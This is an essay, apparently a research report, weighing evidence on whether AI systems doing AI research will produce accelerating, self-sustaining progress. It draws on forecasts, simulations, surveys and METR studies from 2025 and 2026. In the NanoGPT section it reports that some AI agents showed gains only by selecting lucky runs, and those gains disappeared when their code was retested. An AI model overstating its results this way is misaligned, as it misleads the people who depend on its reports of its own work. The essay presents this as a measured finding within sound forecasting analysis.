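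Both criticisms seem right. Lucas's point is a good reason to expect *r* to change, but it doesn't show whether *r* would rise or fall, and Yudkowsky needs further evidence to argue that returns would rise.

### Chess programs and human ancestors

Some of that evidence comes from chess. People kept making progress by rewriting the programs, even though giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power to search further ahead produces only a steady rise in its rating. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, which made it 500 points stronger with about a fifth of the computing power.

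This is a good answer to the claim that exponentially large search problems rule out an intelligence explosion. But it isn't evidence that returns are high enough for one, because human programmers made the improvements, and getting better at chess didn't make the programs better at programming. Later data on Stockfish give an *r* slightly below one, which is mild evidence that returns are not high enough.

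Human evolution is more relevant, because it is the one known case in which general intelligence itself improved greatly. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so progress should have slowed if each improvement to the brain had been far harder to find than the last. But it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*, and brain size grew steadily or slightly faster over time. He concludes that if a blind process kept finding improvements at that rate, a system that could use each improvement to search for the next should speed up.

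One problem is that selection on brains probably became stronger. As our ancestors came to compete more with their wits, more of the differences in their survival depended on intelligence. Stronger selection could have hidden diminishing returns, just as a growing number of researchers can hide them in AI.

Yudkowsky answers with the mathematics of how mutations spread. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 768 generations. Reducing the advantage to 0.3 per cent would lower the chance to 0.6 per cent and lengthen the time to about 7,700 generations. He concludes that improvements can't have become much less valuable, because evolution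 would then have almost stopped.

This limits how far the *reproductive* value of each improvement fell, but a forecaster needs to know its value for research. When people compete for mates and status, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring large rewards, so small gains in intelligence could have spread quickly. Yudkowsky concedes that this probably happened to some degree.

The gains may also be impossible to repeat. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from language and writing, which allow knowledge to accumulate across millions of people and many generations. If most human success came from crossing that threshold, a smarter AI system needn't gain as much over us as we gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky doubts that we have crossed every such threshold. AI systems, for example, can copy a skill directly from one system to another, which people still can't do with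 their brains.

Even if we understood the fossil record perfectly, we would still have to work out how it applies to engineers. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find each step no harder than evolution did, because they can plan ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is useless, but people can imagine the whole wheel before they build it. His argument puts an upper limit on how difficult each level is for engineers, but it doesn't determine how the difficulty changes from one level to the next. The fossil record also covers intelligence only up to the human level, where the forecast has to begin.

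### Counting capability as extra copies

To get numbers, forecasters need to represent smarter researchers in an equation estimated from human ones. They usually convert capability into copies. If replacing a model with a better one speeds up research as much as running four times as many copies of the old model, they count each copy of the better model as four copies of the old one. The improvement then enters the Jones law as if the company had hired more people.

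In their simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that when a company doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a smarter model, the result is worth as much as two doublings in the number of copies. They chose two on thin evidence. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

This choice determines which side of the threshold their best guess falls on. They adjust the computer vision estimate of 1.4 much as Eth and Davidson did. Counting a smarter model as two doublings of copies helps raise the estimate to about 4. The fixed supply of chips and an expected decline in returns before AI takes over then lower it to a median of 1.2. If a smarter model were worth only one doubling, the same steps would give 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

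In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden exclude capability gains and count only improvements that let a company run more copies. They get an *r* of 1 to 2 and conclude that acceleration is still fairly likely. But that calculation omits the reductions that took the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. With the same proportional reductions, 1 to 2 becomes 0.3 to 0.6. On their own assumptions, the case for acceleration therefore depends on researchers getting smarter, which is the part with the least data.

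### A simulation of the whole process

The simulation begins when AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's chips stay fixed from then on. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubles every three months before this point, and that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and growing compute for the rest. A "doubling" is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Eight software doublings therefore count as one year of overall progress.

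**The initial speed-up.** Replacing people in this way multiplies research labour by 900, but progress speeds up by much less. In Davidson and Houlden's economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

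**The change in pace.** After each doubling of software, the length of the next one follows from:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

The quantity *p* measures how much faster software improves when a company adds researchers in parallel. It is estimated at 0.3, the product of 0.6 for duplicated work and 0.5 for the share of progress that comes from labour rather than experimental compute. Doubling the number of researchers therefore raises the pace by 23 per cent. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. The formula assumes that labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of one. If labour replaces compute less easily than that, the simulation is too optimistic.

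Davidson and Houlden use human learning to estimate how far software can improve. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning a profession, and they suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient, or between 100 and a million times allowing for uncertainty.

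They then estimate how far software could go beyond the brain. People see little data in a lifetime, most of it unrelated to their profession, and can't share thoughts directly. They guess how much software could gain by avoiding each handicap, such as a factor of 3 to 300 from better-quality learning material. Multiplying these guesses gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which they cut to 4 to 10 to avoid counting gains twice. They estimate the total distance to the limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

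In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. It therefore drops below one after software has completed a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of the doublings between its starting point and the limit, where *r* is the starting value. That fraction is a sixth for a starting *r* of 1.2 and 72 per cent for 3.6. The steady decline is an assumption, and returns might instead stay near their starting level until just before the limit, or fall sharply early on because further gains need experiments too large for the company's chips.

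Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. These are the probabilities they found:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57 per cent | 41 per cent |
| At least 10 years | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |

For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and another three to get from GPT-3.5 to o3. Allowing time to retrain models barely changes the results. If AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, though this version also uses a higher *r* and a more distant limit.

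Changing one input to their formula at a time shows which guesses matter most. With every input at its median, the formula gives a little over four years of progress in the first year. The table shows the result when one input moves to the end of its range. These figures are approximate, and Davidson and Houlden didn't publish them.

| Input changed | Low value | Progress in the first year | High value | Progress in the first year |
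|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1 year | 32 | 6.5 years |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1 year | 3.6 | 11 years (the limit) |
| Distance to the limit | 6 years | 3 years | 16 years | 5 years |
| Gain from parallel work, *p* | 0.15 | 4 years | 0.6 | 4 years |

If *r* stayed at one, the first year would still bring four years of progress. So in the median case, nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and AI systems improving themselves raise the pace to a peak of only about 1.3 times its starting value. A high *r* matters mainly for the more dramatic outcomes, because ten years of progress in one year requires a long acceleration and a distant limit.

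### Can copies stand in for a superhuman researcher?

One problem with counting capability as copies is that there may be no number of ordinary researchers who could do in a month what one superhuman researcher could. Yudkowsky holds this view about minds in general. He expects larger or faster minds to add more than additional minds would, and better-designed minds to add the most. He notes that no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual work.

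To show how poorly people combine their abilities, he cites a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999. More than 50,000 people played against him, voting on each move, with several strong young players coordinating them. They played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Kasparov could apparently read his opponents' online discussions, which weakens the evidence. His opponents also had no way to copy a strong player's skill to everyone else, as AI systems could.

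Davidson agrees that smarter researchers will probably drive most of the progress. He argues that the model can hold even if a million ordinary people couldn't equal a genius, because it assumes only that a small increase in ability is worth some number of extra researchers, and that later increases of the same size help as much as the first. Suppose that raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) is worth three times as many researchers and makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Six such steps make progress 11 times as fast. In the model, this is equivalent to having 729 times as many researchers, even if actually adding that many people wouldn't speed up progress as much.

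The model therefore unrealistically assumes that copies can replace ability and that extra copies keep helping however many there are. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel. They might, but nobody can check, because all the data on what ability is worth come from people, and the simulation soon goes beyond the human range.

Even within that range, the data are inconsistent. Under the median assumptions, a tenfold rise in effective compute improves a model as much as running 100 times as many copies would, which speeds up research about fourfold. Davidson also estimated the speedup by combining a survey about how much more top researchers achieve than typical ones with an estimate of the compute gap between them, and got only 2.2-fold. Using 2.2 instead of 4 would lower the median *r* from 1.2 to about 0.7. The 2.2 figure is probably too low, since the compute estimate assumes that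 some of the gain goes into running more copies, but the discrepancy is large enough to change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

Critics have also complained that so much mathematics makes guesses look like measurements. They ask why better learning algorithms should improve on the brain by a factor of 3 to 30, and not by 300 or three million. Davidson replies that the model is only four lines long, and that most of the report estimates each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people replace them.

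He concedes the point about the limit of software, which he calls especially speculative, and accepts that a wider range would be reasonable. When he raised the upper bound on improvement beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. This reply is useful because it shows that only the first result depends much on the guess. It doesn't address the value of smarter researchers, which affects both results through *r*.

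### Rival forecasts and their record

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) are much more sceptical. According to Forethought, they doubt that a software-only intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. On Davidson and Houlden's scale, that is about one year of progress at recent rates. Both pairs of forecasters could accept that progress speeds up when AI takes over, but they disagree about how soon AI would run out of improvements it can make without more or better chips.

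In the research supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rely less on *r*. They estimate how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI, then adjust for how much AI speeds up the work. If people would need eight years and AI makes research 16 times as fast, the work takes six months. Davidson and Houlden calculate that their model gives about a 20 per cent chance of faster progress than in the median *AI 2027* scenario.

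This method's estimate of human time already includes the growing difficulty of research, but the forecaster still has to guess how much a superhuman researcher speeds up research. *AI 2027* puts this multiplier at 5 for an AI system that matches the best human programmers and at 417 for one that surpasses the best human researchers. The method therefore avoids the need to measure *r* but depends on a multiplier that no one has measured, because no one has observed a system of the second kind.

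In 2025, METR asked a panel about a related possibility, and the panel's forecasts gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Davidson and Houlden's 57 per cent is much higher, but it assumes that AI has already taken over the research, so the two forecasts are compatible, though both could be wrong. If 57 per cent is right and tripling requires AI to take over the research first, the panel's range implies a 14 to 35 per cent chance that this happens early enough.

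Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

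This is a reason to distrust low forecasts from the same kinds of people, perhaps including METR's panel. But it reflects the general pace of progress rather than *r*. Benchmark scores can rise faster than expected because companies bought more chips, collected better data or hired more people, even if each unit of research effort achieves no more than before. A forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be badly wrong about what happens when AI takes over the research and the number of chips is fixed.

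### Below, near and above human ability

There are specific reasons to expect the returns to capability to change around the human level, but most published estimates treat *r* as one number that changes slowly.

Until AI can do all the work, people do whatever it can't, and their speed limits the whole project. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work at 100 times human speed. People still take as long as before to do their 10 per cent, so the project goes only about nine times as fast. If AI learns to do 99 per cent, it goes 50 times as fast, and at 100 per cent it goes 100 times as fast. The last few skills bring much larger gains than the earlier ones, even if each is no harder to learn. An elasticity measured while people still do a tenth of the work would not reflect these larger gains.

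Progress could also get harder near the human level. Models learn much from text and worked examples that people wrote, but there are no examples of research better than the best human research. AI systems would have to produce such examples themselves and check them without a more capable teacher.

Beyond that level, a researcher who had read and understood everything on the internet might easily make many discoveries that people had missed because no one person could connect the facts. Easy improvements would then be plentiful again for that researcher. Alternatively, experiments might become the main obstacle, and extra intelligence would help little. In Yudkowsky's comparison of fields, mathematicians need little except thought, whereas astronomers have to wait for telescope time. AI research is somewhere in between, and its position could change as thinking takes fewer resources.

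Data from below the human level can't show which of these effects is stronger. The table shows three invented, smooth curves of research speed against ability, with the best human researcher at 1 on both scales.

| Ability | Steady returns | Returns that surge | Returns that level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 40 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,000 | 1.25 |

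Up to the level of the best human, the curves differ by about 1 per cent, far less than the error in any measurement of research output. At twice that level, they differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. A forecaster who fitted a line to the first two rows would see no sign of either alternative.

These curves are contrived, and Yudkowsky argues that a sharp bend exactly at the human level is unlikely without a reason for it. People aren't a natural limit of intelligence, so there is no obvious reason why building smarter minds should suddenly get harder there. This is a fair general argument against expecting a barrier at that level, but it is weaker for AI systems that learn from human work and share their research with people, because the human level is a special point for them.

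Davidson has suggested checking whether the returns to ability change at the top of the human range. One could compare the speedup in research from replacing the tenth-best person in a field with the best to the speedup from an equal step in ability near the middle. If the step at the top adds more, a model in which every step adds the same amount probably underestimates how much researchers better than any human would speed up research.

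## What has been measured since AI joined AI research

By 2026 AI systems were writing code, running experiments and proposing changes at the companies that build them. Researchers can now start to measure how much AI research speeds up when models improve, instead of inferring it from what happened when companies hired more people. The evidence so far comes mostly from surveys, usage figures and benchmark trends, and all of it is about models that still work alongside people.

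### What one point of capability has to be worth

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their three-term condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They had almost no evidence for one term, how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how strong that response would have to be to meet the condition.

They set the returns to research, *r*, at 1, because software efficiency, staff and chips had each been roughly tripling every year. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. If a gain in software efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute, a 1 per cent gain adds about 0.065 points. With *r* at 1, progress slows unless those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, so a whole point has to raise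 it by about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point has raised research effort by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. If research effort did quadruple over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9 per cent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the 15 per cent threshold, so they conclude that AI research probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet.

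The conclusion depends heavily on *r*, so the table repeats the calculation for the values of *r* implied by published efficiency rates, assuming research effort triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues give the 15 per cent threshold for *r* = 1. The other figures are new calculations using their formula and do not come from a published study.

| *r* | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points | Is a fourfold rise enough? |
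|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 42 per cent | about 800-fold | no |
| 0.83 | 19 per cent | 19-fold | no |
| 1 | 15 per cent | 12-fold | no |
| 1.14 | 13 per cent | 9-fold | no |
| 2.1 | 7 per cent | 3.2-fold | yes |

The conclusion reverses if *r* is above roughly 1.8. Anson Ho guesses that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which gives an *r* of 2.1. If he is right, the same survey implies that AI research has already crossed the threshold.

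The 6.5 figure could also be wrong, because it is based on the response to training compute. If many innovations only help in larger training runs, better software on fixed chips would add fewer points. If the response were half as large, the threshold at *r* = 1 would double to 31 per cent.

Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If all the uplift came from the last eight points, each of them would have raised research effort by about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold even if *r* is 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising. In a note on the paper, two of them describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

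### Why uplift on tasks overstates the gain in research effort

The fourfold figure refers to people's work, which is only one input to research. Salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing models. If that is also labour's weight in research effort, making every researcher four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Spread over 16 points, this increase is 3 per cent a point, well short of even the 7 per cent threshold. At that rate, progress would sustain its own acceleration only if *r* were above 5. The reversal in the last row of the table therefore holds only if total research effort quadrupled, which the survey didn't measure.

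AI also changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher used to make one chart of an experiment's results and now makes four in the same time. The uplift on charts is fourfold, but the three extra charts may rarely change what the researcher does next. People did the most valuable tasks first when their time was scarce, so the tasks AI adds are probably worth less on average.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a researcher's own uplift may leave out what AI agents do without supervision and doesn't count the experiments a company avoids through the AI's better judgement. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, an AI model's better judgement saved a good deal of experimental compute. If that carries over to large projects, AI makes chips as well as people more productive, and multiplying uplift by labour's share gives too low an estimate.

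Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an estimate that doesn't use surveys. It uses AI labour's share of the research budget to measure how much extra AI labour adds to research effort. An earlier study of the trade-off between training a model and running it implies that one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. For a point to raise total effort by 15 per cent, AI labour would have to account for about half of the research budget at the upper figure and all of it at the lower. No company publishes this share, but in mid-2026 it was probably far below half. The estimate of 15 to 30 per cent is old and combines two studies of different tasks, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that research is below the threshold.

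### Surveys, merged code and compute use

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found a self-reported uplift of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold rise in effort over the same 16 points works out to 4 per cent per point, half the rate implied by the Anthropic survey.

Self-reports are poor evidence of the size of the effect. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its previous research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The Mythos Preview card has similar limits. One of its results comes from 18 respondents, 4 of whom thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the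 tools around it.

Randomised trials would be better evidence, and METR has run some. In early 2025, AI tools slowed down the experienced open-source developers it studied. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting later models speed developers up materially, but warns about the trial method. AI has probably become more useful since early 2025, given that the surveys and trials agree on the direction. Their estimates of the amount differ too much to settle which side of the threshold research is on.

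In tests of research skill, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This is an improvement in judgement, but the percentages don't measure how much time a better choice saves, which could be an afternoon or a month.

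Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

A simplified calculation shows what they could disagree about. Suppose coding has a fixed weight in research, and more code can partly make up for a lack of other work. An eightfold rise in code then multiplies research output by 8 to the power of that weight, which is 2 if the weight is a third and 2.8 if it is a half. Suppose instead that every unit of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work, and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double both. An eightfold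 rise in code would then be impossible unless most of the new code did little for the research.

That last possibility is quite plausible. One reader replied to Kwa that their team can test more product ideas now that code takes less work to write, but finds good ones about as often as before. AI systems may also write longer code for the same job. The rise in merged code is strong evidence that coding takes much less work at Anthropic than it used to, but much weaker evidence that research is twice as fast.

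OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. It might have grown from 0.1 to 10 per cent, or only from 0.01 to 1 per cent, which would matter much less.

Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. That seems right, since the company could have used those chips for experiments. But the figure measures how much AI labour OpenAI used, not how much that labour produced. The increase also means research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. If it is, and software efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, *r* is now below the calibration's value of 1.

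### NanoGPT, where anyone can see who improved what

Public contests record the improvements themselves. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each record comes with its code and a description of the change, so readers can trace the idea and see whether an AI agent contributed. Some of the ideas matter outside the contest. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, began there and is now widely used.

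In April 2026, METR's *Notes* published a classification of human and AI contributions to the contest. It sorted 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 by the depth of the change and the origin of the idea. The average record reduced training time by about the same percentage throughout that period. METR later found that the human effort behind each successful contribution had also stayed roughly constant.

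If both findings hold, each further percentage gain takes no more effort than the last, so *β* in the Jones law would be close to zero. METR finds this surprising, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The effort figures come from interviews with two prolific contributors and from a language model's guesses about how long each change took. Contributors can also borrow ideas from the rest of the field, so their work on the contest may be only a small part of the research behind its records.

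METR (2026) used these effort figures to compare agents with people. It defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same amount. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure includes the cost of experiments as well as the cost of running the agent, which matters in AI research because experiments are expensive.

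The two contributors' answers implied that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then gave six AI agents a record from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and let them spend more than $10,000.

The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their code, because the models had selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. A $3,000 horizon corresponds to a gain of only about 1.2 per cent at the human rate. METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 per cent of the best agents' changes.

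An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget won't necessarily beat a person on a $10,000 budget when it is run ten times. METR explains this with a model of apple picking. Agents quickly and cheaply pick the apples they can reach, and then more spending brings little. People are slower but can reach higher branches. A better AI model can reach more of the tree, so a rise in the horizon from one generation to the next is more informative than how much one agent gains from a larger budget.

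The study probably understates what AI can do for research. Experiments took 70 to 90 per cent of the spending in most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to many chips, which the agents used wastefully. The agents also worked alone. Companies mostly have a person pick the direction and an agent write the code, and the two together might do better than either alone. On the other hand, developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would distort a test of general research ability.

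METR concludes that autonomous agents have not had a dramatic effect on progress in the NanoGPT contest. This is better evidence than any of the surveys about what research AI can do alone. But the contest's training runs take less than two minutes, and some frontier research ideas can only be tested properly with a very large run.

### Counting discoveries

Contests cover a narrow set of problems. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public time series of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to test whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These series measure research output, so the test doesn't rely on people's own impressions of their productivity.

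Discoveries can come faster simply because more work goes into finding them. If twice as many people search for security flaws and they find twice as many, nobody has become more productive. The same is true if a company spends a hundred times as much on AI to search for flaws and finds a hundred times as many.

A mathematical result shows how large this effect can be. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes how OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to prove that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. The proof adds one to a count of discoveries, but by the rough conversion that Chan and colleagues use, in which 500,000 tokens equal a day of a researcher's work, it took 260,000 days of work, or more than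 700 years for one person.

The 88 hours and the 700 years measure different things. The 88 hours show how quickly AI can now produce some results. To estimate returns to research, a forecaster also needs to know how much work a result took and whether the next one of similar difficulty will take less.

### The fall in OpenAI's prediction error

The most striking sign of acceleration since AI joined the research is a change in text-prediction error. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal record of this error (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*) and proposed that AI developers use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards.

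OpenAI measured the perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of two means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the usual prediction error, or loss. OpenAI measured base models, before the reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason through problems.

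Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, which lowers perplexity by about 2 per cent a year. After a break in February 2026, it fell by 0.156 a year, which lowers perplexity by 14 per cent a year. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first.

The timing fits an acceleration caused by AI, since coding agents had become much more useful by then. But the earlier fall was so slow that a small error in measuring it would change the ratio a lot. If the true fall before the break was 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the later fall is only 3.5 times as fast.

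Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. The flat line therefore partly reflects what OpenAI was working on, and the steep one may reflect its return to research it had neglected.

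gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, builds a full alternative explanation out of this. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used the chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. No AI researchers are necessary. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but argues that any explanation involving AI has to do better than it.

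This is a strong objection because one backlog can produce a steep line for a while. If the backlog explains the break, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the saved research and the spare chips. If AI assistance explains it, the fall should stay fast or get faster. There are fewer than ten months of data after the break, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

Better data could have lowered the loss as well. Sunehag reports that developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier, and that frontier models are trained on selected public code. A model trained on a much larger amount of recent code may predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at everything else. The break might have been smaller for prediction error on novels or medical papers.

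There are also doubts about the test itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage that used to take 1,000 tokens now takes 900, and the model's total loss on the passage stays the same, the loss per token rises by 11 per cent. Without a correction, such a change would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the earlier line too flat, but it wouldn't explain why the loss fell quickly in 2026.

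### Turning prediction error into software efficiency

Even if the break is real, we can't use it in the Jones law until we convert it into software efficiency. That requires each model's training compute and a scaling law for this sample of code, and OpenAI's loss record alone provides neither.

The same fall in loss can imply very different rates of software progress, depending on how much a tenfold increase in effective compute lowers log-perplexity. Suppose, as an invented example, that it lowers log-perplexity by 0.1. A fall of 0.156 a year then means that effective compute grew 36-fold a year. If OpenAI's training compute grew tenfold a year, software efficiency grew 3.6-fold, about the same as most historical estimates. If a tenfold increase in effective compute lowers log-perplexity by only 0.05, effective compute grew about 1,300-fold a year. With the same growth in training compute,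 software efficiency then grew about 130-fold, far more than those estimates.

Loss also doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this limitation when he published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If we treat these as ECI points and use the response of 6.5, the 22-point gap corresponds to about 30 times as much effective compute.

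In 2026, loss fell seven times faster than its earlier trend, while the ECI stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A base model could be much better at prediction but gain less from long reasoning than its predecessors did, so benchmark scores would keep rising at the usual pace. Even as a hypothesis, this is a reason not to treat the faster fall in loss as sevenfold faster progress.

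### An earlier acceleration, and a later one at Anthropic

The acceleration appears earlier in benchmark scores, in 2024. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, and checked how well each predicted scores from the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine whether the faster pace was itself increasing.

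AI systems doing research can't have contributed much to that acceleration. It began when OpenAI and others trained models to reason before answering, and METR's trial found that AI tools were still slowing developers down in early 2025. Capability growth can therefore speed up by a factor of two or more because people found one good method, so faster growth in scores isn't evidence of a feedback loop until we have ruled out causes of this kind.

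For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

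Different ways of analysing the benchmarks put this estimate of the speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but that this reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well. Since Mythos was a new and larger family of models, some of the apparent speed-up may be a one-time benefit of its size.

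The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break that year but show one of about the same size in late 2025, so each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If reasoning caused OpenAI's acceleration and AI assistance caused Anthropic's, it is odd that the two look so alike and that the frontier hasn't sped up twice. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

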